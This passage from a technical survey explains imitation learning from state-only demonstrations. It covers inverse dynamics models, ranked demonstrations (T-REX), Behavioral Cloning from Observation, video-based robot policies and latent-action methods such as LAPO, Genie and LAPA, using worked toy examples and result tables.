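Here q is the position of the joints, q̇ their velocity, q̈ their acceleration and u the torques that the motors apply. M, C and G account for inertia, the forces that arise from rotation, and gravity. The positions, velocities and accelerations determine the left-hand side, so only one set of torques satisfies the equation. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is close to zero when the robot's motion contains no randomness, and extend the result to limited randomness.

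Cheng and colleagues rely on the same condition as Yang's proof, that only one action could have produced each change, though they describe their condition as much weaker. They add a reason to think that ordinary robots meet it. Their reasoning requires full states, including velocities, and a demonstrator with the same body as the robot in the same environment. A video of a person's hands on a jar meets none of these requirements.

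The dispute affects how to interpret Yang and colleagues' robot experiments. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the demonstrator scored 5,747, GAIL scored 5,509, and GAIfO scored −1,415. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap between GAIL and GAIfO to inverse dynamics disagreement. If Cheng and colleagues are right about such robots, most of that gap must have another cause, perhaps that GAIfO is harder to train.

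Yang and colleagues' remedy, IDDM, fits either explanation. It adds a bonus for varied actions and states to GAIfO's objective, and it raised the Ant score to 2,800. Variety limits the disagreement when the learner can't see the demonstrator's habits. In the walking and jumping example, a learner that always jumps has a disagreement of 2.30, compared with 0.51 for one that walks and jumps equally often. But varied actions also help a learner explore, which could improve its score even if there were no disagreement to reduce.

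### What the learner finds out by practising

An imitator learns something about cause and effect when it practises. Because it chooses its own actions, the changes that follow are evidence about p(s′ | s, do(a)), or what those actions do when this particular learner takes them. A recording of somebody else cannot replace this evidence.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that even with unlimited demonstrations, the learner still has to search for the right actions through practice. For example, a video might show a light coming on when somebody out of shot presses one of 1,000 buttons. The learner knows it should turn on the light but still has to find the button. In the worst case, the amount of practice needed grows in proportion to the number of actions, so going from 10 buttons to 1,000 multiplies it by 100. If the demonstrations include action labels, the number of demonstrations needed for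 a comparable guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, so the same increase roughly triples it.

MobILE explores deliberately. It uses the learner's practice to train two forward dynamics models and compares their predictions. The models disagree where the learner has little experience, so MobILE adds a bonus there to offset the penalty for departing from the demonstrator's states. The bonus shrinks as the learner gains experience and the models come to agree. On five simulated tasks, MobILE matched or beat methods that had action labels. Without the bonus, it learned slowly, and on some tasks it never matched the demonstrator.

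On the grid, a MobILE learner might try moving from B to C because its two models disagree about what would happen. After a few tries, both would predict the move correctly, and the learner would then know enough to plan the short route. It would still go back to the detour, because the objective again penalises states that the demonstrator didn't visit. GAIfO doesn't train a forward dynamics model. Its learner keeps what it learns about actions only in its policy, and its practice concentrates on the demonstrated path as training goes on. Neither learner has a reason to find out what is beyond E.

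### Ranked demonstrations

The copying argument assumes that the demonstrator's behaviour is the only standard available. If somebody can say which of several recordings is better, that is no longer true. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method called T-REX on this idea. It needs recordings ranked from worst to best, with no action labels. It trains a network to assign a reward to each state, so that better recordings have higher totals. If R(i) and R(j) are the totals for two recordings, the network's probability that j is better is

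exp R(j) / (exp R(i) + exp R(j))

and training raises this probability whenever j has the higher rank. A reinforcement learner then practises with the learned reward.

Suppose a second recording on the grid wanders back and forth between B and C and takes ten moves to reach E, and a person ranks the six-move detour above it. A reward of −1 for every square entered gives the detour a total of −6 and the second recording −10, so the detour is the better recording with a probability of 98%. A learner trained on that reward would take the four-move route, although neither recording contains it.

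A different reward, +1 for each visit to F, G or H, explains the ranking almost as well, with totals of 3 and 0 and a probability of 95%. A learner trained on this reward would move back and forth along the top row forever. More recordings with more varied faults would help to rule it out, such as a low-ranked recording of that same back-and-forth movement.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. They gave it 12 recordings per game, made by agents at different stages of training and ranked by their true scores, and hid the score display from the network. T-REX beat the best recording in seven games. BCO, which received the same recordings, did worse than the average recording in all eight. The table shows five of the games. The learners' results are from the best of three training runs.

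| Game | Best recording | T-REX | BCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |

In Q*bert, the learner found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the recordings showed. The learned reward tracked the true score poorly in that game, so the result may be partly due to luck. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games than for winning ones, much like the pacing on the grid. In Hero, the learner didn't score at all.

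Ranking by true score gives the method more help than it would usually have. When online workers ranked the recordings instead, their judgements agreed with the true order between 63% and 88% of the time, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In simulated robot tasks, Brown and colleagues also ranked recordings by when a learning agent had made them, assuming that it improved with time. Results were comparable on most tasks.

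Rankings show which outcomes are better but not how to achieve them, so the Atari learners still had to practise for 50 million frames. A direct reward can serve the same purpose as a ranking. Torabi and colleagues' review describes a method that infers the demonstrator's actions and then uses an occasional reward to improve on them. The method outperformed the demonstrator in most experiments.

### Copying movements or copying results

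What the learner copies also depends on what the state includes. If the recording of the jar tracks every finger, the objective is lowest when the learner's fingers move the same way. If it tracks only the jar and the lid, a robot can clamp the jar and twist the lid with a gripper. Psychologists similarly distinguish emulation (achieving the same result by other means) from over-imitation (copying steps that serve no purpose).

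A looser standard is often necessary because the learner's body can't make the demonstrator's movements. No policy can then reach the objective's lowest possible value, and the closest match may not be a useful way to do the task. Burnwal and colleagues describe methods that first identify which of the demonstrator's changes the learner can reproduce and then match only those. Torabi and colleagues' review covers another approach, in which the discriminator compares states separated by random gaps in time. This helped when the two agents had different actions available.

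Tracking only the jar wouldn't remove every needless step. If the demonstrator loosened the lid, tightened it again and then took it off, the lid's movements would include the mistake, and the learner would repeat it. Comparing only the first and last frames would let the learner skip that step, but any other method that ended with the lid off would also count as success, including hitting the jar against the edge of the table.

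## Inverse dynamics: inferring the action from the change it made

GAIfO and MobILE learners practise after receiving a demonstration, and they have to practise again for each new task. A learner could instead find out in advance which changes its actions produce. Given a recording, it could then infer the missing action label for each change and train by ordinary behavioural cloning. This inference requires an inverse dynamics model, written p(a | s, s′).

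### Behavioral Cloning from Observation

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, built a method called BCO on this idea. It has four steps:

1. The learner takes random actions and stores each state, action and next state.
2. Training fits an inverse model to these records by raising the probability it gives to the action the learner really took.
3. The inverse model labels each change in the demonstration with the most probable action.
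4. Behavioural cloning trains a policy on the labelled demonstration.

Only the first step requires the learner to act. That step doesn't depend on the task, so one inverse model can label demonstrations of many tasks. The learner can also practice somewhere safe, which matters if it is learning to drive a car.

BCO gives the inverse model only the part of the state that describes the learner's body, so that the model stays independent of the task. For an arm reaching towards a target, the input includes the arm's joints but not the target's position. This suits reaching better than opening jars, because a model without information about the lid can't distinguish turning a lid from turning an empty hand.

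The experiments compared BCO with three methods that had the demonstrator's action labels, including GAIL and ordinary behavioural cloning.

| Simulated task | Practice steps before the demonstration | BCO's result |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 1,000 | Matched the demonstrator |
| Driving a car to a target point | 2,000 | Worse than the methods with labels |
| Reaching a target with an arm | 5,000 | Better than GAIL when demonstrations were few |
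| Running on four legs (Ant) | 500,000 | Almost as good as GAIL |

GAIL needed at least 40 times as much practice to reach the same performance. A variant called BCO(α) keeps practising after the demonstration. The learner runs its cloned policy, adds the results to its records, refits the inverse model and labels the demonstration again. This improved performance on the three harder tasks, but the extra practice offsets part of the reduction. With five demonstrations, the Ant task took between 0.6 and 3.4 million extra steps, depending on the setting.

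Random practice is the weak point, because a robot that moves its joints at random seldom starts walking, and its inverse model must then label changes unlike any in its records. That may be why BCO did poorly at hopping and walking in the GAIfO experiments. Radosavovic, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *State-Only Imitation Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, faced the same problem with a simulated five-fingered hand, which has too many possible movements to explore at random. They trained the policy and the inverse model together, so that as the policy improved, it produced more relevant practice for the inverse model, which then produced better labels. On four tasks, including opening a door and hammering a nail, the hand did about as well as one trained with the true labels. But it also received each task's real reward, so the inferred labels account for only part of that result.

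### Labelling other people's recordings

The labelled data can come from someone other than the learner. In Video PreTraining (VPT), Baker and colleagues (2022) trained an inverse model on contractors' Minecraft play with recorded actions. They used the model to label gameplay videos from the internet, then trained a policy on those videos by behavioural cloning. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (Morin, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) credits VPT with introducing this two-step method and lists later uses in driving, computer control and robotics.

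This method suits games and computer use because everybody uses much the same keyboard and mouse, so the learner can execute the commands inferred from a stranger's video. Standard Intelligence's screen recordings are also split into a small labelled set and a vast unlabelled one. Generalist-IDM-1B is an inverse model for keyboard and mouse input.

Robotics researchers also infer actions for generated videos. According to *VeriTouch* (2026), a system called DreamGen adapts a video model to a particular robot, generates clips of that robot doing new tasks and infers actions for them. The labelled clips supplement real demonstrations. *VeriTouch* itself generates touch signals as well as images, and screens both before its inverse model labels them. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) synthesises robot video from video of people. Its inverse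 model takes two frames one second apart and outputs 20 successive joint commands to move the robot from the first to the second. The same model works for three robots, with a tag to indicate which one is shown.

Nobody acted in a generated clip, so there are no true actions for its labels to match. The labels are useful only if a robot that executes them gets the result shown in the clip.

### The labels depend on the training behaviour

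The formula for an inverse model follows from Bayes' rule. The probability that an agent is in state s, takes action a and arrives in s′ is

p(s) π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a)

To get the probability of a given the change, divide this by the same quantity summed over all the actions b that the agent might have taken. The factor p(s) cancels, leaving

p(a | s, s′) = π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a) / Σ_b π(b | s) p(s′ | s, b)

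The effects of actions, p(s′ | s, a), are the same for every agent with the same body and surroundings. The policy π depends on which agent produced the training data, and it affects the label whenever more than one action could have caused the observed change.

Take a door that moves with probability 0.8 when someone pushes it. When nobody does, the wind moves it with probability 0.2. If the learner practises by pushing half the time, its inverse model gives a moving door this probability of having been pushed:

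(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Now the model has to label a recording of someone who pushes only 10% of the time. The correct probability is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

Most of this door's movements are due to the wind, but the model still gives 0.8. Over 1,000 moments, the demonstrator's behaviour looks like this:

| | Door moves | Door stays still |
|---|---|---|
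| Demonstrator pushes | 80 | 20 |
| Demonstrator doesn't push | 180 | 720 |

BCO uses the most probable label, so it marks all 260 movements as pushes, and the cloned policy pushes 26% of the time instead of 10%. Training on the model's full probabilities is worse. The model assigns a push probability of 0.8 when the door moves and 0.2 when it stays still, so the policy pushes in 0.8 × 26% + 0.2 × 74%, or about 36%, of moments. The most probable labels are 80% accurate, but labelling every moment "no push" would be 90% accurate.

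The learner can correct the error if its practice has taught it the two effects. The demonstrator's door moved 26% of the time, so the push rate q must satisfy

0.26 = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)

which gives q = 0.1, and with it the correct label of 0.31. This is the same equation as for the television, but practice has supplied two of the three unknowns.

Repeated practice can also remove the error. Suppose that in each round the learner refits its inverse model using only practice data from its newest policy, then clones the full probabilities. Its push rate falls from 50% to 36%, then 27%, and eventually approaches 10%. If it clones only the most probable labels, the rate stops falling at 26%, because even at that rate a moving door was more likely than not pushed.

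Morin and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the labelled and unlabelled recordings come from the same policy. They prove that, under this assumption and with unlimited data, the method recovers the demonstrator's policy exactly. BCO's random practice and contractors' play may not meet the assumption. A difference between the two policies does no harm where only one action could have produced each change and the training data include that action, because π then cancels out of the formula. If Cheng and colleagues' argument about robot joints is correct, it therefore also supports labels inferred from full robot states.

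### Why an inverse model is not a causal model

An inverse model needs the next state as an input, so it can infer the action only after the change has occurred. It doesn't give the probability that pushing will move the door. If a stiffer door moves with probability 0.4 when pushed and 0.1 otherwise, and a learner pushes half the time, the probability that it had pushed when the door moved is again 0.8, even though pushing works half as often.

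Bayes' rule can be rearranged to recover the missing quantity:

p(s′ | s, a) = p(a | s, s′) p(s′ | s) / π(a | s)

This requires two more models, one of how often each change occurs and one of how often the agent takes each action. The result is still how often s′ followed a in the training data. It equals the causal effect p(s′ | s, do(a)) only if nothing hidden influenced both the action and the outcome.

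Actions with identical effects cause a separate problem. If pushing a door with a hand and pushing it with a shoulder move it equally well, p(s′ | s, a) is the same for both and cancels when the two are compared. The label then depends only on how often each kind of push appeared in the training data.

When actions are continuous, the model may output a compromise between two valid actions. BCO's model predicts an average for each part of the action. If an arm can pass a vase on the left or the right, the average path would hit the vase. *IRIS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that several short motions can produce similar visual progress, especially during contact or when part of the scene is hidden. It uses a diffusion model, which can represent several distinct answers.

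An inverse model also cannot identify actions missing from its training data. If π(a | s) is zero, the model gives action a zero probability, however well a would explain the change. A learner that had only ever pushed doors would, on seeing somebody pull one open, label the action as something other than pulling.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much narrow training data affect an inverse model for a simulated robot arm. They trained the model on 30 demonstrations for each of ten tasks, then had it follow frames from successful demonstrations instead of predicted ones, so that prediction errors could not affect the results. The robot succeeded 76.7% of the time with the object layouts from training and 19.5% with new ones. Pretraining the same model on random robot movements raised success with new layouts to 56.5%. The random data had no task labels and mostly showed the robot achieving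 nothing in particular, but they covered many more combinations of movement and result.

### Why an inverse model often needs fewer labels than a policy

Recovering a past action is often easier than choosing the next one. In a maze, a one-square move to the right means the action was "right", wherever it happened, but a policy has to learn the way out to choose the next move.

Morin and colleagues used mazes to show how much this matters. Given enough data, a linear classifier, which is a very simple model, learned the inverse model perfectly, because subtracting one position from the next gives the direction, but the same kind of classifier never learned the route perfectly, even when trained on every position. A larger network could learn the route, but it needed more labels than the inverse model did, and the gap grew with maze size.

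The rule is so simple partly because the demonstrator never walks into walls. If it did, its position wouldn't change, and subtraction would no longer give the direction.

The gap between the policy and the inverse model widens when the goal varies. When the exit moved from one recording to the next, the policy couldn't succeed without the exit's location as an input, but the inverse model didn't need it, because a step to the right makes the same change whatever the goal.

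Inferring actions also helps when the demonstrator chooses at random. Suppose a demonstrator crosses an empty grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, flipping a coin at each square to choose between two equally good moves, right and down. A policy trained on a few labelled crossings must estimate the odds of each move from examples that appear to conflict. The inverse model is given the next square as well, which determines the move. In Morin and colleagues' experiment, the more random the demonstrator's choices, the worse behavioural cloning did with few labels. Cloning from inferred labels suffered much less.

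In terms of entropy H, which measures uncertainty, the general rule is

H(a | s, s′) ≤ H(a | s)

Seeing the next state can't increase the average uncertainty about the action. Morin and colleagues also prove that, given unlimited unlabelled video of the same demonstrator, the resulting policy's error, measured by KL divergence, is no larger than the inverse model's. In that case, a small labelled set that produces a good inverse model is enough for a good policy.

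In nine of 16 simple video games, inferred labels gave far better results than cloning the labelled data alone, but in the other seven they gave modest gains or none. The average gain was larger in games where the character moves only when the player acts. Momentum, gravity and moving platforms make the action harder to infer because they cause part of each change. The advantage was especially large in a task of pushing a T-shaped block, where the action is simply the position the pusher should move to, so the next frame shows it almost directly.

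### Predicting a video and reading the actions from it

An inverse model can also control a robot directly. A video model, trained without action labels, predicts frames of the task being done. The inverse model infers the commands that would produce each predicted change, the robot executes some of them, and the video model predicts again from the new camera image. In symbols, the combined policy is

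π(a | s) = ∫ h(a | s, s′) v(s′ | s) ds′

where v is the video model and h is the inverse model. Morin and colleagues show that with unlimited unlabelled video, this policy is the same as the one obtained by labelling the video and cloning it.

The division of labour is attractive because only the inverse model needs data from the robot. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) presents VERA, which uses one video model for both a robot arm and a 16-jointed hand, with a separate inverse model for each. VERA's inverse model first learns how much each pixel p will move for a small change in each motor command. This is a matrix J(p) for each pixel. Given the motion v(p) between two predicted frames, it then finds the command a that minimises

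Σₚ ‖J(p)a − v(p)‖² + λ‖a‖²

J is a small forward dynamics model that the robot can learn from its own undirected movements. The λ term biases the solution towards the smallest command that explains the motion, whereas an ordinary inverse model is biased towards commands that were common in its training data. If tightening the grip moves no pixels, the inferred command is zero. According to the paper, VERA can't infer force from images and is less accurate when little visibly moves.

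In simulation, VERA succeeded 94% of the time with an arm and 70% with the hand. A standard inverse model with the same video planner scored zero on both. With a real arm and simple instructions, VERA succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 90% for DreamZero, which predicts video and actions together. When VERA failed, its predicted video generally showed the task being completed, so the error was in turning the video into commands. VERA did better than DreamZero on harder instructions, such as pressing the button that matched a wrench's colour. On real robots, *TC-IDM* (2026), which follows the path of the tool through generated video, averaged 61% overall but 38% on soft objects in tasks it had not trained on.

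### Why a convincing video may not be executable

Failures can also come from the video. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, separated errors in the video from errors in the inverse model by keeping one inverse model fixed and changing the video it received. They trained the inverse model on 9,637 hours of robot data, then tested it on simulated tasks that neither it nor the video models had trained on.

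| What the robot followed | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Recorded actions, replayed | 72.3% |
| Actions inferred from recorded video | 57.0% |
| Actions inferred from Wan2.2's predicted video | 0.3% |
| Actions inferred from Cosmos's predicted video | 0.4% |
| The same, after extra training of Wan2.2 | 47.0% |
| The same, after extra training of Cosmos | 51.7% |

The inverse model explains the drop from 72.3% to 57.0%. Almost all the rest of the drop came from the predicted video. Wan2.2 and Cosmos, two general video models, rendered the background in detail but drew the gripper flat or with impossible fingers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Imagined Futures to Executable Actions*, give the general reason that video models are trained to make video look realistic, and the few pixels that determine an action contribute little to how realistic it looks.

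The extra training addressed those pixels. Zhao and colleagues passed each predicted frame through the frozen inverse model and penalised the video model if the inferred action differed from the recorded one, or from the action inferred from the real frame. The penalty is small for an error in the wallpaper, which barely changes the inferred action, and large for an error in the gripper's position.

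The penalty uses recorded actions from other tasks, so the 47% is not a result for video without action labels. The same inverse model was also used both to train the video model and to infer actions from its output, so the video model could have learned quirks that only this inverse model can translate into the right actions. Such quirks can't explain the whole gain, because a trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the task in the simulator.

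The inverse model's own training data also mattered. With 500 hours of data, the robot succeeded on 1.7% of unseen tasks even when it followed recorded video. The form of the action was just as important. In a separate comparison, a version that predicted movements in the picture's coordinates scored 29.2%, while one that predicted them in three-dimensional coordinates tied to the training environments scored zero.

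In *OpenWAM*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an inverse model could stay frozen while the video model learned a new task. They restored a simulator to moments from the demonstrations and tried different actions from each, whether or not those actions achieved anything. An inverse model trained on both the demonstrations and these alternatives averaged 84.0% on four new tasks, compared with 21.5% for one trained on demonstrations alone.

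The effect of also giving the inverse model the written instruction and the earlier frames depended on the training data. When the model was trained on demonstrations alone, this extra context raised success from 25.8% to 97.8% on the original tasks and from 21.5% to 44.5% on the new ones, though the robot never succeeded on two of the four new tasks. When the training data also included the alternative actions, the context cut success on the new tasks from 84.0% to 47.0% and slightly lowered it on the original ones. The context probably let the model guess what a demonstrator would usually do next (the π in Bayes' rule) without learning much about how commands produce changes.

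### Video first or action first

Some systems instead choose an action before predicting the video that should follow. Yu and colleagues compared four arrangements on simulated tasks like those in the training data, using the same starting model and training recipe for each.

| Arrangement | Average success |
|---|---|
| Predict video, then infer actions from it | 98.6% |
| Predict both separately | 98.0% |
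| Predict both together | 97.6% |
| Choose actions, then predict video | 96.8% |

Predicting the video first scored highest, but by less than two points over predicting the action first, and every arrangement scored close to the maximum. Predicting the two separately did almost as well, so on familiar tasks the robot hardly needs to use the predicted video.

*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of designs that differed in whether the part of the model that chooses actions could see the predicted future. Seeing it raised success by about 15 points when the camera, lighting, layout or other conditions differed from training, but lowered success by two to four points on a benchmark with familiar conditions.

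Tang and colleagues then altered the predicted future while the robot was working. Adding noise to its content changed the chosen actions by less than 1% and had little effect on success. Swapping the order of its two parts cut success by 24 to 32 points under changed conditions. These models predict video and actions jointly, without a separate inverse model, and they seem to use the predicted future as a rough guide to what comes next. An inverse model that inferred each command from the exact change between two frames should have been much more sensitive to the noise.

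## Latent actions: learned substitutes for missing action labels

The inverse models described so far learned from recordings that included real commands. An inverse model can also learn from video alone. Without recorded commands to learn from, it outputs a code of its own, which researchers call a latent action. Ideally, the code is the same whenever the demonstrator does the same thing.

### Compressing a change into a code

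For example, a video might show an arcade claw machine whose claw hangs from a one-metre rail. Each button press moves the claw 10 centimetres left or right, but the buttons are out of shot.

Training uses two networks. The inverse model h takes two successive frames, o and o′, and outputs a code, z = h(o, o′). The forward model g takes the first frame and the code, and has to reconstruct the second frame. The networks train together to make this quantity small:

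average of ‖o′ − g(o, z)‖² over all pairs of successive frames

The forward model needs the code because the first frame doesn't show which button the player is about to press. Suppose players press each button half the time, and we measure the error by the claw's position. Without a code, the best prediction is the average of the two results, which leaves the claw where it was and gives a squared error of 10² = 100 every time. With one code for each direction, the error falls to zero. The inverse model therefore learns to distinguish left from right without labels.

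This works only if the code is small. If it had room for a whole frame, the inverse model could copy the second frame into it and the forward model could copy it out. The error would be zero, and neither network would have learned anything about the claw. Limiting the code's size, which is called an information bottleneck, is meant to prevent this. A frame of 160 by 90 pixels has 14,400 pixels, whereas a choice among eight codes carries three bits. The forward model already has the first frame, so those three bits reduce the error most when they describe what changed. Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, add the hypothesis behind the approach, which is that where actions have predictable results, the shortest description of what changed is the action itself.

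### From ILPO to LAPO

An early version had no inverse model. Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2019), in *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation*, built ILPO, whose forward model G makes a separate prediction for each of a fixed number of codes. Training corrects only the prediction that came closest to the real change:

minimum over z of ‖(s′ − s) − G(s, z)‖²

Each code comes to represent one kind of change. Another part of the network learns how likely each code is in each state, which gives a policy over codes. The learner then practises briefly in its own environment. After each action, it finds the code whose prediction best matches the result, and so learns which of its actions goes with which code. Edwards and colleagues compare this to watching a friend play a video game before picking up the joystick.

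ILPO needed fewer than 100 steps of practice to match the demonstrator at balancing a pole on a cart and at swinging up a two-part pendulum. BCO did worse with the same amount of practice because it had to learn its whole inverse model from those steps. In CoinRun, a platform game that the learner saw as images, ILPO beat BCO but fell short of the demonstrator, and in some runs it learned nothing. ILPO also did worse when the demonstrator always made the same choice in a given state.

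Correcting only the closest prediction can go wrong. A code with a slight early lead wins more often, so it gets more training and wins more often still, until the others fall out of use. Schmidt and Jiang found that ILPO's policy collapsed in several games whose levels kept changing. Their own method, LAPO, brought in the inverse model and has three stages:

1. The inverse and forward models train together on video. LAPO replaces each code with the nearest entry in a learned list, a step known as vector quantization, so the inverse model has to reuse a limited set of codes in different situations.
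2. The inverse model labels every change in the video with a code, and behavioural cloning trains a policy that outputs codes.
3. The learner connects the codes to real commands, using either a small labelled dataset or practice with a reward.

Schmidt and Jiang tested LAPO on the 16 games of Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically, using video from skilled agents. After 4 million frames of practice, LAPO matched the demonstrators on average, while the same kind of reinforcement learner starting from scratch reached 44% of their level. LAPO beat the demonstrator in nine games. It could do more than copy because it practised with each game's real score. Without any practice, a decoder trained on fewer than 256 labelled transitions did as well as the learner that started from scratch did after 4 million frames.

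Adding more labels helped only up to a point. The decoder received the code but not the state, and Schmidt and Jiang suspect that the same code sometimes stood for different actions in different states. In the game BigFish, each action had four separate clusters of codes. The clusters were more fragmented in games where the screen scrolls with the character, probably because the code also had to describe newly visible scenery. Without quantization, the fragmentation was worse and practice was less successful.

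LAPO also assigns an action to the moment its effect becomes visible. If a player pressed a button and the claw moved a second later, the code for the press would appear a second late.

### Genie and LAPA

In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) used latent actions to let people control generated video. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on 30,000 hours of internet video of platform games, and limited it to eight action codes. A person gives Genie a picture and picks a code, Genie generates the next frame, and the person picks again. Players have to try each code to learn what it does. Bruce and colleagues report that each code had a consistent effect across different pictures.

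The Genie paper also tested this on CoinRun, a game the model had almost certainly never seen. Genie's inverse model labelled videos of a skilled agent with codes, and a policy learned to predict those codes by behavioural cloning. With 200 samples labelled with true actions to translate codes into buttons, the policy solved as many levels as one cloned from the true actions. The translation used only the code, not the current frame, so each code must have meant much the same thing throughout the game. This is better evidence of consistent codes than LAPO's fragmented clusters.

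*Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (Ye, Jang and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to robots. Its method, LAPA, describes each change with four codes, each from a list of eight, which allows 8⁴ = 4,096 sequences. A large vision-language model learns to predict the codes from an image and an instruction. It then learns a real robot arm's commands from 150 labelled demonstrations per task. The table compares success on three tabletop tasks after different kinds of pretraining.

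| Pretraining data | Target during pretraining | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 21.2% |
| One robot dataset | True actions, same base model as LAPA | 32.6% |
| The same dataset | LAPA's codes | 36.8% |
| 220,000 videos of people | LAPA's codes | 34.0% |
| Many robots' data pooled | True actions (OpenVLA) | 43.9% |
| The same pool | LAPA's codes | 50.1% |

It is surprising that codes could work better than true actions. Ye, Jang and colleagues suggest that true actions tie the model too closely to the robot that produced them, and the test used a different arm. But the gaps are small. Each figure comes from 54 trials, so a four-point gap is about two trials, and OpenVLA used a different base model. In a simulation where pretraining and testing used the same robot, true actions scored 77% and codes 62%.

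In the same simulation, LAPA was compared with an ordinary inverse model trained on labels, as in VPT. With 1,000 labelled demonstrations, LAPA succeeded 62% of the time and VPT 44%. With 7,000 demonstrations of only one type of task, the two did equally well on familiar objects, but VPT did better on new ones. Latent actions therefore seem most useful when labels are scarce.

On the real arm, LAPA reached the right object more often than OpenVLA, but it was weaker at grasping and tended to close the gripper too early. In the videos of people, some codes also stood for camera movements, which no command to a robot arm can reproduce.

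### Meeting the objective without learning actions

A model can reach a low reconstruction error without learning codes that stand for actions. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, by Sébastien Lachapelle, describes three ways this can happen, all of which are possible with the claw machine.

The code can simply copy the next frame. The claw's position is a single number, so even a one-number code can hold it. If the claw moves from 50 to 40 centimetres, the code is 40, and if it moves from 30 to 40, the code is also 40. The forward model predicts perfectly, but opposite buttons have the same code. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) found experimentally that information from the next frame leaked into the code in trained models.

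The forward model can also learn to predict without using the code. Suppose the best toy is in the middle and every player heads straight for it. The claw's position is then enough to predict its next move, so the inverse model can output the same code every time without making the predictions worse. ILPO's trouble with demonstrators who never varied their choices fits this pattern.

Finally, a code can mean different things in different states, like the action names in the television example. If code 1 meant left on one half of the rail and right on the other, and code 2 meant the reverse, the predictions would still be perfect. But a decoder that received only the code would press the wrong button on half the rail. Giving the decoder the position as well would fix this, but it would then need labels from both halves.

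The loss does not distinguish these solutions from the intended one. *Reconstructing Is Not Acting* (2026) notes that the loss specifies neither which parts of a change should enter the code nor how the forward model should use them.

### When the codes must match the actions

Lachapelle proves that under certain conditions, the best solution has none of these faults. The demonstrator chooses one of k actions, and the state and action together determine the next state, s′ = f(s, a). The learner has at least k codes. Its inverse model gives each code a probability q(z | s, s′), and training minimises

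average of ‖s′ − g(s, z)‖² + β H(z | s, s′)

H is the entropy of the inverse model's output, so the added term penalizes spreading probability over several codes, and β > 0 sets the size of the penalty. Both g and q must be continuous, meaning they don't jump suddenly as the state changes.

With unlimited data and the conditions in the table below, the theorem states that there is a function v from actions to codes such that, wherever the demonstrator takes action a,

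q(z | s, f(s, a)) = 1 if z = v(a), and 0 otherwise

and v(a) ≠ v(b) for any two different actions a and b. In other words, each action has one code, the code is the same in every state, and no two actions share it.

The claw machine illustrates the reasoning. Under the conditions, a solution exists with no reconstruction error and no entropy, so the best solution must have neither. Every probability that the inverse model gives to an observed change is therefore 0 or 1. For a press to the left, the probability of code 1 is a continuous function of the claw's position on the rail. Since it can only be 0 or 1, it must be constant, so "left" keeps the same code along the whole stretch. At any position where players sometimes press left and sometimes right, the two presses have different results. The forward model makes only one prediction per code, so the two buttons need different codes.

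| Condition | What it rules out | Where real video fails it |
|---|---|---|
| An action in a given state has only one possible result | Codes that record luck, such as whether the claw slipped | A frame doesn't show how tight a lid is, so the same twist may or may not move it |
| That result changes smoothly as the state changes | Sudden jumps that would let a code switch meaning | Hands make and lose contact abruptly, and editors cut between shots |
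| Different actions always have different results | Actions that no frame could separate | A firm grip and a crushing one can look the same |
| The states in which the demonstrator takes an action form one connected region | A code that means different things in different regions | Clips come from separate kitchens, with no states in between |
| For any two actions, the regions overlap | One code shared by two actions | People unscrew lids from closed jars and pour from open ones |

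The last two conditions concern what the demonstrators did rather than how the machine works. If the clips showed only the two ends of the rail, code 1 could mean left at one end and right at the other, because no recordings from in between would force its meaning to stay the same. The overlap condition would fail if players always pressed right in the left third of the rail and left in the right third, and every clip ended when the claw reached the middle. A single code meaning "towards the middle" would then be enough to represent both buttons.

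Ordinary video of people probably fails all five conditions, and people also don't choose from a finite list of actions. But the theorem shows only that the conditions are sufficient, so codes can still be useful when the conditions fail. For example, scrolling games break the condition that results be predictable, because the frame doesn't show what lies beyond its edge, yet Genie's codes still translated well in CoinRun. To require less of the whole scene, *World Action Verifier* (2026) applies the theorem only to the part of the state that an action affects. It makes further assumptions so that the learner can separate that part from the rest.

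Lachapelle and Schur resolve the same ambiguity with different assumptions. Schur allows an action to have random results but requires several demonstrators with suitably different habits. Lachapelle needs only one demonstrator but allows no randomness, so a television that sometimes switches by itself would mislead his learner.

Both learners still need a few labels to match codes to commands. Lachapelle's theorem covers an action only in states where the demonstrator took it. If no player pressed left in the last 20 centimetres of the rail, the recordings would not determine what the forward model predicts for "left" there.

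### Discrete or continuous codes

Lachapelle offers the theorem as an explanation of why discrete codes work well in practice. A code from a finite list can't shift gradually as the state changes, because there is nothing between code 1 and code 2. With continuous codes, the code for "left" could shift gradually from −1 at one end of the rail to −2 at the other, and the forward model could correct for the shift without raising the loss. A code that copies the claw's next position is an extreme case of this shift.

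Lachapelle's explanation doesn't quite cover the systems that inspired it. LAPO's quantization picks the nearest entry in a list, so the inverse model can jump from one code to another between neighbouring states. Lachapelle's proof excludes such jumps. He conjectures that they could cause problems in methods like LAPO, but the paper has no experiments to test this.

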